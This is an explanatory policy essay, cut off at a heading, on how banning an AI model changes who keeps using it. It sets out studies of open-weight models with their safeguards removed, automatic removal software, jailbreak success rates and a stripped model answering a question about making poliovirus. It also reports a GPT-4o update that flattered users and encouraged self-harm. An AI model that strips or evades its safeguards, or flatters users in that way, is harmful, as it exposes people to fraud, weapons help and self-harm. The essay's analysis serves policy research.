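# How prohibiting an AI model changes who uses it and how they modify it

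## Why a riskier user base need not mean more risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the program on data. States, online platforms, employers and developers sometimes prohibit a particular model, meaning that they forbid people to have, use, host or distribute it.

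Some users obey a prohibition and others keep using the model. Those who continue have shown that they will break a rule to keep it, and they may be just as ready to remove the protections its developer built in. If so, dangerous users make up a larger share of those who remain. Total harm need not rise, because the group is also smaller, and the number of dangerous users in it can fall even as their share rises.

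### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people send requests through an app or a programming interface. Models offered this way, such as Claude from the US company Anthropic, are called hosted models. A developer can also release an open-weight model, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1, by publishing the weights so that anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several steps between full secrecy and full openness. Some companies, for instance, keep the weights but let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

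Safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. A hosted model can have all of these safeguards at once because every request passes through the provider's machines. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards.

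A downloaded copy of a model keeps only the safeguards it learned in training. Filters are separate programs, which the user can leave switched off, and nobody else sees the requests. Someone who wants to remove the trained safeguards can soon do so too. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and protective techniques can only make this more laborious. A stripped model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on common, harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

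The safety training of hosted models can be compromised too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers did this to an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. But the provider of a hosted model can close an account or withdraw the service, which nobody can do to a model that strangers have downloaded. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it could not take back the copies people already have.

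### Whom a prohibition binds

In 2026, US officials reportedly considered forbidding companies to use Chinese open-weight models. Many companies would comply with such a ban to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations, though the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found much of the existing use by American firms hard to track. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected in July 2026 that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with the open ones, so the ban he opposed would have helped his company.

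Other rules apply to the sites that distribute models. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025. Such a site is a chokepoint, one of the few intermediaries through which most copies pass. Delisting a model there makes new copies harder to find, although people who already have copies can keep and share them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this added difficulty as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on published weights can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

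A state can go further and make possession a crime. The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does so for one narrow class of software, tools made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children. The offence covers the adapted tool but not the general-purpose image model underneath it. Internet companies that store such a tool for a user are not liable if they did not know what it was and remove it promptly once they do. The offence was not yet in force when the Act received royal assent.

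Finally, a provider can refuse service to a country or a class of people, by choice or under orders. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Kahn (2026) reported that same night that Anthropic had switched both models off for all customers. Khawam explains that the company did so because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Such an order could not have removed copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

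Hosted and open-weight models also differ in what people can do once they get around a ban. Someone who circumvents a block on a hosted model, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location, still uses the same model, with its filters and monitoring running. They would have to switch products to get a model without those safeguards, whereas someone who keeps a banned open-weight model already has everything needed to remove its safeguards.

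### Counting users and counting harm

One worry about banning a model is that law-abiding users will leave and only those who ignore the law will remain. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects this argument, which he likens to the gun lobby's slogan about outlaws and guns. He wants a ban on models that fail a safety review, and points out that governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material knowing that some people will disobey. He argues that bad actors would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company's servers to run them, and that US law can reach both. He adds that driving a model underground would make it unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

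That last point is weaker than it looks, because ordinary companies and users are not the people anyone fears. If only they leave, the worry about who remains is correct. The argument about chokepoints does apply to dangerous users, but it also has limits. Gomes notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio now run compressed models on consumer hardware, without a cloud company.

To see what the worry implies for harm, it helps to write the harm down. Aggregate risk, the harm expected from all users together, is a sum over types of user:

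R = Σ Nᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of users of type i, sᵢ is the share of them who use a stripped copy, and hᵢ is the expected harm from each person who uses one. The types might be hobbyists, companies and fraudsters. The sum leaves out harm done by people who keep the safeguards on. A prohibition lowers Nᵢ when people stop using the model (deterrence) and raises sᵢ when people who had kept the safeguards switch to a stripped copy (conversion). The overall share of stripped copies can also rise only because users who keep the safeguards leave in greater proportion. This composition effect changes the average harm per user but does not add to R.

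Suppose that 1,000,000 people use an open-weight model and 50,000 of them, or 5%, use stripped copies. A ban removes 80% of the 950,000 ordinary users and 30% of those with stripped copies, leaving 190,000 and 35,000. There are now 15,000 fewer people using stripped copies, though their share of all users has tripled to 15.6%. A reporter who sampled the remaining users would see the higher share and might conclude that the ban had backfired.

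The number of stripped-copy users would return to 50,000 if 15,000 of the 190,000 remaining ordinary users (7.9%) converted to stripped copies. In general, the break-even conversion rate is the number of stripped-copy users who quit divided by the number of ordinary users who stay. The table shows results under different assumptions.

| What the ban removes | Ordinary users left | Stripped-copy users left | Stripped share | Conversion that cancels the gain |
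|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the ban) | 950,000 | 50,000 | 5.0% | n/a |
| 50% of ordinary users, 30% of stripped-copy users | 475,000 | 35,000 | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| 80% and 30% | 190,000 | 35,000 | 15.6% | 7.9% |
| 95% and 30% | 47,500 | 35,000 | 42.4% | 31.6% |
| 80% and 0% | 190,000 | 50,000 | 20.8% | 0% |

If a ban deters 30% of stripped-copy users, the stripped share and the safety margin both rise as it drives out more ordinary users. When it drives out 95% of ordinary users, nearly half of the remaining users have stripped copies. But so few ordinary users remain that almost a third of them would have to convert to bring the number of stripped-copy users back to its pre-ban level. The share is therefore a poor guide to whether a ban has worked, and can rise even when the number of stripped-copy users falls.

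The last row should worry supporters of bans. If the ban deters nobody who strips safeguards, their number stays at 50,000, and any ordinary user who starts stripping them adds to it. If 1% of the remaining ordinary users do so, 1,900 more people have stripped copies than before the ban, even though 760,000 people have given up a useful tool. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the 30%, which is invented, like the other figures here.

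Stripped copies also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 users commit fraud with theirs and the other 49,000 want a model that will write violent fiction. If all 15,000 who quit are fiction writers, the number of stripped copies in use falls by 30% and fraud does not fall at all. The same reasoning applies to converts. An office worker who moves to a stripped copy out of irritation with refusals raises s for a type of user whose h is close to zero, while a fraudster who used to work with the safeguards on and now removes them raises s for a type whose h is high. Even an accurate count of stripped copies can therefore overstate or understate the change in harm.

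### What happens to the people who leave

In the main example, 775,000 people stop using the forbidden model, but most of them still have the task they used it for. Moving to another product that serves the same purpose is called displacement, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the other product. A company that switches from an open-weight model to a hosted one gains filters and monitoring. But if the 15,000 people who gave up stripped copies load a stripped copy of another open-weight model, 50,000 people still use stripped models of some kind, and the apparent improvement came only from counting one product.

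The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a related idea, "marginal risk", which is how much releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. By the same reasoning, forbidding one of several equally capable open-weight models removes little risk if the others stay legal and their safeguards are easy to remove.

Gomes makes the fullest case that displacement does damage. He argues that restriction without a supervised alternative moves demand from places where it can be audited to informal channels, foreign providers and private machines. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is good evidence that people evade prohibitions, but the survey counted organisations, so it doesn't show how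 many employees broke the rules, how many stopped using the tools, or whether those who continued took up anything riskier. Gomes expects a restriction to work better when it comes with monitored and subsidised access to an approved alternative, though he expects some people who specifically want to avoid oversight to evade it anyway.

Some harms of a prohibition, such as the loss of updates, don't show up in a count of stripped copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a corrected version of an open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it, and a user who is hiding a forbidden copy has fewer places to get the correction. Nobody was centrally monitoring downloaded copies before the ban, so there was no central monitoring to lose. But a cloud company has a partial view of customers who run an open-weight model on its servers, and it can lose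 that view if the ban sends them to their own hardware.

Defensive uses are harder to assess. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely. A ban would discourage some of this use, because a small firm that checks its own software for flaws with an open-weight model is more likely to obey than the attackers it fears. Amodei, in the Anthropic statement, doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders and would test models before release to find out. Much depends on the field, since a programmer can repair a flaw soon after finding it, but Amodei expects defence against an engineered virus to take years.

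### When possession is already a crime

The example assumes a value for conversion, but economists who study law enforcement have an account of what might drive it. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) took the expected punishment to be roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters like a certain loss of $100. He argued that heavier penalties do not always deter more, because offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000". Marginal deterrence is the restraint created by the additional penalty for the graver act.

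The same reasoning applies to a law that makes it a crime to possess a certain open-weight model. If the fine is $10,000 and the police catch one owner in a hundred, the expected penalty is $100. Unless another law applies, that penalty is the same whether the owner keeps the model's safeguards or strips them, so an owner who has already accepted the risk faces no extra penalty for the more dangerous version. Under a law that punished only stripped copies, an owner could avoid the $100 expected penalty by keeping the safeguards.

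The lack of an additional penalty for stripping safeguards is a real argument against flat bans on possession, but it explains less conversion to stripped models than it first appears to. Where stripping was legal before the ban, there was no additional penalty then either, so on this account a user who kept the safeguards last year has no new reason to remove them. The flat ban fails to deter stripping, which is different from encouraging it. For the ban to cause conversion, something else must change as well. Perhaps the official download has vanished and most remaining copies are stripped, or perhaps the user once cared about the licence terms and no longer sees the point.

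Enforcement can also restore the gap. Stigler expected the state to pursue serious offences more persistently, which raises the chance of punishment even where the penalty is the same. Police looking for fraud will find fraudsters with stripped copies before they find hobbyists with unaltered ones. Fraud also carries its own penalty, whichever model the fraudster used.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, later modelled people who choose among levels of a harmful activity when the authorities monitor every level equally but can punish each differently. They concluded that the best policy legalises some range of very minor acts. The British offence roughly follows this approach, because it covers adapted tools but not ordinary image models. But making, adapting, possessing and supplying such a tool all carry the same maximum of five years in prison, so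 only the judge's discretion below that maximum can give a person who supplies one to others a longer sentence than a person who keeps one.

### Harms that grow with numbers and harms that need one person

So far h has been an average, which is adequate for many harms, such as fraudulent messages and fake sexual images. Each additional misuser adds a similar amount of harm, so if the number of misusers falls by 30% and those who leave are typical, the harm falls by about 30%. A ban that deters only casual misusers still reduces these harms, because casual misusers cause part of the total.

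A deliberately started pandemic would be different, because one success is enough to cause it. The chance that at least one of n people with the intention and the means succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each person's independent chance of success. If ten such people each have a 1% chance, the total risk is 9.6%, and a ban that stops three of them lowers it to 6.8%, a nearly proportional reduction. If each has a 50% chance, the same ban lowers the risk only from 99.9% to 99.2%. The familiar claim that a ban achieves little because one determined person is enough is therefore right only when such a person is likely to succeed.

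A ban is least likely to stop these people. In the main example, the ten could be anywhere among the 50,000, and the 15,000 who quit would probably include none of them. Conversion also matters little here, because an irritated office worker with a stripped copy is not going to culture a virus. A ban could do more to prevent this kind of harm by limiting the supply of stripped models than by making people fear punishment. One skilled person can strip a model and share it with thousands who lack the skill, so a hosting site that removes the stripped version makes it harder for a would-be attacker who couldn't have made one to get it.

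How much this matters depends on what the models can do. MacCarthy recounts that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model stripped of its refusals how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test showed that the refusals were gone, but not whether the answer would have worked in a laboratory. There is reason to take it seriously because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model of the time on a test of practical biological knowledge, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the general lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at several months. A ban that comes after a dangerous model's release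 has to deal with every copy people have already made. It can miss many of those copies and still be worth having against fraud, but it may not prevent an engineered pandemic if even a few copies remain with people who would attempt one.

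## Removing safeguards when it is legal

Many people have already removed the safeguards from open-weight models, so the practice would predate a ban on one. The Taiwanese news outlet Sun Media (商傳媒, 2026) reported in September that no US federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. The government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release excludes open models. In the week of the report, a start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with safeguards removed. It was aimed at developers annoyed by the caution of hosted models such as Fable 5. The start-up promoted it for offensive security work, but it still refuses to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

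Private rules only loosely restrict models without safeguards. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for either purpose. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the models behind 52 web applications offering services such as unfiltered chat, erotic role-play and hacking help, and found that the applications broke the licence terms of at least 25.5% of the open models they used. People who ignore a licence that nobody enforces might still obey a criminal law, so these violations are weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban.

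### How many stripped models there are

The most detailed count of models stripped of their safeguards is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by Garcia, May and colleagues at the research firm 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything posted by 15 prolific uploaders. This gave them 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026, which they sorted into categories using OpenAI's GPT-5. It rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies, most of which other people had made by shrinking an existing stripped model to run on ordinary computers. A similar search of GitHub, a code-sharing site, found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model.

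No person checked the sorting, so the counts could be too high or too low. Other researchers used different methods and found totals of the same order of magnitude. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 modified models and copies on Hugging Face by September 2025, although his search terms included "roleplay", which can also describe models with intact safeguards. Lin and colleagues started from about 1,200 models they knew to lack safeguards, followed the links between models and training data, and identified 11,598. They tested 84 of these and confirmed that all 84 lacked safeguards. Their total includes models that never had safeguards, including the most popular one, which has over 19 million downloads.

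Models stripped of their safeguards are still well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face, but their number is growing quickly. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, broadcast in May 2026, reported over 6,000 models stripped by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

Garcia and colleagues also traced where the underlying models came from. Western developers made 57% of them and Chinese developers 38%. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. They attribute the rise to availability. Four fifths of the Chinese-based uploads derive from Alibaba's Qwen models, which are popular for many purposes, and the largest redistributors copy both Chinese and Western models. A ban on Chinese models alone would therefore not affect most existing stripped models.

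### What happened when removal became automatic

Removing safeguards was cheap even when it took skill. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a large model in 2024 for less than $200. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on a safety benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, reports that people have stripped the protections from some large open-weight models within days of their release. In late 2025, a programmer released free software that removes safeguards automatically. The head of one AI security company told NPR that anybody with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do what once took a senior specialist.

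Supply rose immediately after the software appeared. People had uploaded about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before, and they uploaded about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Over the same period, the number of people who had ever produced one rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. The software accounts for 54% of the originals made in early 2026. That leaves about 150 a month made in other ways, still well above the old rate, though some of these may be unlabelled products of the same software, since a fifth of all the originals carry no information about how they were made.

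This near-fourfold rise happened without a ban. If a government had outlawed a popular open-weight model in November 2025, the same figures would have looked like proof that prohibition drives people to strip safeguards. Because the number of stripped models is already rising steeply without a ban, anyone who blames a ban for a rise has to show that the rise would not have happened anyway.

Programmers were publishing about 30 applications a month built on stripped models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, before the removal software existed. Garcia and colleagues link this acceleration to a service that lets people install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the service, whereas only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of stripped models, which the service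 offers by default, is used in 30% of the applications. These figures suggest that most builders take whichever stripped model is easiest to install. The timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the growth, because software of every kind that uses AI was multiplying in 2025.

### What people use them for

Removing a model's safeguards makes it much more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. For requests such as writing a script for a phishing scam, compliance rose from about zero to more than 75%. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. In the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark, two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.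 However, these rates do not show whether the answers would work.

Ordinary models also give harmful help. About a third of the responses in that benchmark gave real help towards a weapon or an attack, although 25 of the 27 models tested still had their safeguards. Presenting a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had already found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, would help develop software attacks with its safeguards in place. Where safeguards are this weak, a user who switches to a stripped copy gains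 little new ability to do harm.

The applications on GitHub give some idea of what people want. General chatbots make up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. Garcia and colleagues classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. They had no category for harmless ones. Their definition of malicious covers fraud, hacking and malware, but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards, so the 25% does not measure crime. Only nine of the applications exist specifically to generate malware. Most of the projects seem to have few followers. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. However, serious criminals have little reason to publish their tools on GitHub.

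Lin and colleagues studied web applications and underground forums, which are closer to actual customers. One of the 52 applications they found reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. On three forums they found 32 listings related to models without safeguards, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children. Experienced members also taught newcomers how to build their own versions of criminal chatbots that others sell. Thirty-two listings is not many, but the teaching matters more, because it shows that would-be criminals who lack the skill to set up a model without safeguards can find help.

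NPR's examples are just as mixed. Several people on the social network X said they had used stripped models to make pornography. A member of a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used one to work out how much explosive would destroy a building. Researchers also described lawful uses, such as police simulating possible terrorist attacks. Frustration with refusals is common among defenders too. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, describes how an autonomous AI system attacked the company, which turned to a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards of US models had hampered its defence. Although that model had not been stripped, the case shows that people can have good reasons for wanting a model that refuses less.

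There is little evidence of harm done specifically with stripped models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided practical help, linked to over 70 deaths, but that total covers AI tools of every kind. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays the AI commentator Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is only weak evidence against the direst predictions, since attackers rarely disclose which model they used and investigations take longer than a month.

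### Why downloads do not count users

By September 2025, the models in Sokhansanj's collection had about 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single popular version of Qwen with its safeguards intact. Download counts can be higher than the number of users, since someone who loads the same model on a newly rented cloud computer every day for a month adds 30 downloads. They can also be lower, because someone can download a model once and pass it to 100 friends. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user. The total also leaves out downloads from other sites and about a tenth of the collection, for which Hugging Face had no figures.

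Most use of stripped models in 2025 was probably on people's own machines, where nobody can count it. Sokhansanj found one stripped model among 529 when he looked at a large service that resells access to models over the internet. Since then, companies have begun to sell such access openly. Garcia and colleagues describe one that commissioned its own stripped model and charges $0.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input. A government could enforce a ban far more easily against a company like that than against someone running a stripped model on a laptop.

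So nobody knows what share of an open-weight model's users have a stripped copy, or how many of them intend harm. The 5% in the earlier example could be far too high or too low. After a ban, researchers could still count uploads, public applications and forum posts. The counts would show whether the trade had become less visible, but not whether fewer people were using stripped models at home.

### What a ban would and would not change

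Prohibition is less likely than some fear to push people to learn how to remove safeguards, or to create a market for those who can. The figures above show that free software has largely replaced the skill and that thousands of models without safeguards are already available. Anyone with a suitable computer can get one today, which suggests that most people who still use the ordinary version either prefer it or have never thought about the matter. A ban would not give them any new ability to get a model without safeguards.

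A ban could still give people a reason to remove a model's safeguards, such as the loss of the official download, and because removal is so easy, even a weak reason might be enough. A company employee who uses an approved version at work would be unlikely to look for one without safeguards. A hobbyist who is used to downloading models from strangers might, and would need only a few minutes. Because safeguards are already easy to remove, a ban could create only limited new capability, but many people might still switch to versions without them.

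The case for acting against distribution is that few people handle it. Three redistributors made 52% of the compressed copies that Garcia and colleagues found, and the largest, which takes requests from the public and runs a partly automated service, made 36%. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts served 85.8% of downloads. Almost all of this happens on Hugging Face, which would not need a new law to act. Its content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), lets it moderate kinds of content that the policy does not yet list. Making stripped models harder to find should also deter some people, if easier removal nearly quadrupled the supply and easier installation helped applications to spread.

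Deleting the originals would achieve little. Only 24% of the people who produce stripped models also redistribute them, so most copies are in accounts that the producer does not control. Others made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals. Removing the redistributors would do more, but even without the three largest, about 3,900 copies would remain, an average of slightly more than one per original, and a user needs only one model that works. Removing those three accounts would also hurt ordinary users, because one of them offers more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them unrelated to stripping.

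There has already been a partial test of removing models. After Garcia and colleagues had collected their data, the account and models of the second-largest redistributor, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face. They write that copies of its models remain elsewhere, but they do not say how many or whether downloads fell, so the effect of the removal is unclear. In October 2026 Hugging Face also took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. That takedown tested very little, because the same maker still had another stripped GLM-5.3 and several other models on the site a month later, according to Stokel-Walker.

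If Hugging Face tried harder to remove models stripped of their safeguards, other hosts could still offer them. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they had identified on Hugging Face had also spread to at least one of five other large platforms. Users have organised before to save models that a host banned, moving image models of real people to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The developer of the automatic removal software told NPR that he is working to keep the software available if the big platforms take down stripped models. Redistributing models takes little skill, so newcomers could replace the accounts that a host closes, though they would have to attract users from scratch.

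Pressure on hosts would therefore mainly deter casual users, and it would affect future models more than existing ones, because people keep the copies they already have. When a much better model comes out, a fraudster with an old model stripped of its safeguards has to find a stripped copy of the new one elsewhere or make it himself, and the lack of a download page could slow him down.

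## Cryptography export controls in the 1990s

Stripped AI models spread without any prohibition. In the 1990s, however, the United States did restrict strong encryption, software that anyone could copy, and enough time has passed to see what followed. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Americans could use it freely at home, but the State Department controlled its export under the same law as weapons. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, that law's list of covered goods, the US Munitions List, included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits.

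### Why firms made two versions

A key is a secret number, and its length in bits (binary digits) determines how many numbers an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A typical home computer of 2004, testing a million keys a second, could try them all in under two weeks. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the same computer would need about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key. Specialised hardware was much faster, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had a machine that cost $250,000 to build and could break 56-bit keys. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for anyone to search.

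American firms needed a licence to sell a web browser with 128-bit keys abroad, but not at home, where customers wanted the protection. Firms such as Netscape and Microsoft therefore made a 128-bit browser for Americans and a 40-bit one for everyone else. Websites had to work with both, so the standard protocol for secure web pages, then called SSL and now TLS, came to include deliberately weak "export-grade" settings.

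In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department and relaxed the limit. For two years, a firm could export 56-bit products if it submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery, a feature that would let the authorities obtain a user's key. If a product already had key recovery, the firm could export it at any key length after a single review. Export browsers could also switch to 128 bits when they connected to a server with a special certificate. At first only financial institutions could get these certificates, but in 1999 online shops, healthcare organisations and insurers became eligible too.

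### PGP, Bernstein and the end of the controls

In June 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10 Year Anniversary*, recalled sending it to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider that political activists around the world could reach, and the other uploaded it to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that PGP soon spread around the world despite measures to prevent its export. Volunteers also came forward to improve it. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, wrote that the second version, released in September 1992, had much better cryptography and came in ten foreign languages.

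Shortly afterwards, the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the export law, a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. He maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the case without giving a reason. One of them, William Keane, stressed that the law had not changed. Anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first", he said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether Zimmermann had exported the program by giving it to friends who posted it online.

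Zimmermann believes the investigation helped make PGP popular, though he has an interest in that claim and gives no user numbers to support it. The investigation clearly didn't stop PGP from circulating, and in 2001 he described it as just about the only way anyone encrypted email.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption software online, but the law required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain an export licence first. He sued the government with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, arguing that the controls violated his right to free speech. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel accepted that source code, the text in which programmers write software, is a form of speech. In 1999 two of the three appeal judges sided with him. Their court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed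 the rules before the rehearing.

The government announced the change in September 1999, and new regulations followed on 14 January 2000. Browser makers stopped shipping the weak version once the rules changed. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the controls that remained: a review of products before sale, reporting after export, and licensing for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The government had faced pressure from Congress and industry as well as from Bernstein's lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes a bill to promote secure online trade that a Senate committee approved in 1999 but that went no further, and American software firms complained that they were losing business.

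### Who complied and what everyone else used

The large American software firms complied. They sold openly under their own names, so the government could easily have punished them. Their ordinary foreign customers used the 40-bit version because it came with the browser, and most had no reason to notice. US law didn't forbid them to own stronger encryption.

The export rules also burdened smaller American developers. Hecker (2000) wrote *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* for people who wanted to work on open-source encryption software, whose code anyone can read and change, and told them to consult a specialist lawyer before distributing any. A volunteer writing free software could more easily leave the encryption to someone abroad than find a lawyer.

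Strong encryption was also available from suppliers outside the United States. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used one of five strong methods, with keys longer than 56 bits. Britain had the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The researchers had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged their quality to be about the same as that of American ones. Some foreign firms cited the export controls in their advertising, warning that American products might mean red tape and weak encryption.

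The foreign products included add-ons that let users keep an American export browser while restoring the protection the law had removed. WebSecure, from the Irish and British company Baltimore Technologies, diverted a browser's traffic through its own programs, which encrypted it. SeguriPROXY, sold by a Mexican firm, also protected the connection between browser and website. X-PRESSO, from the German firm Brokat, provided a secure channel for online banking. All three products used 128-bit keys.

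Brokat benefited considerably from the controls. An advisory committee to the US government, whose 1998 report Hoffman and colleagues reproduce, found that the company entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Brokat scarcely existed in 1994, but by 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption by then brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, and banks that had first come to it for encryption remained customers for its other software.

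Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). The table also includes the December 1997 survey that Hoffman and colleagues updated.

| Survey | Products from outside the US | Countries outside the US | US products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey, December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, May 1999 | 805 | 35 | not fully updated |
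| Schneier and colleagues, February 2016 | 546 | 54 | 304 |

All these numbers are minimums, and the surveys used different methods. In 1999 the researchers concentrated on finding new foreign products, so some of the rise since 1997 may come from searching harder. In 2016 the researchers asked readers of a security blog for help, then searched app stores and the web. They found very few of the 1999 products. They attribute the lower foreign total to the internet, which lets customers in every country use the same product. The fall therefore doesn't show that foreign suppliers disappeared once American firms could compete.

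The 1999 survey showed that a determined buyer abroad could get strong encryption. It did not show how many people used the foreign products, or how many more there would have been without the controls. Schneier and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it showed the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption abroad. The 1999 researchers left the causes of the growth to later work. They also had some interest in the result. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, helped pay for the survey, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, an American security firm that by then owned PGP.

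The two surveys are still good evidence that the people the government most wanted to monitor could get strong encryption. A criminal needed only one good foreign product, and there were dozens. The people who still used the 40-bit browser were mainly those who didn't know or care how long their keys were, so the users whose messages the government could still read easily were probably of least interest to it.

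### The case for the controls

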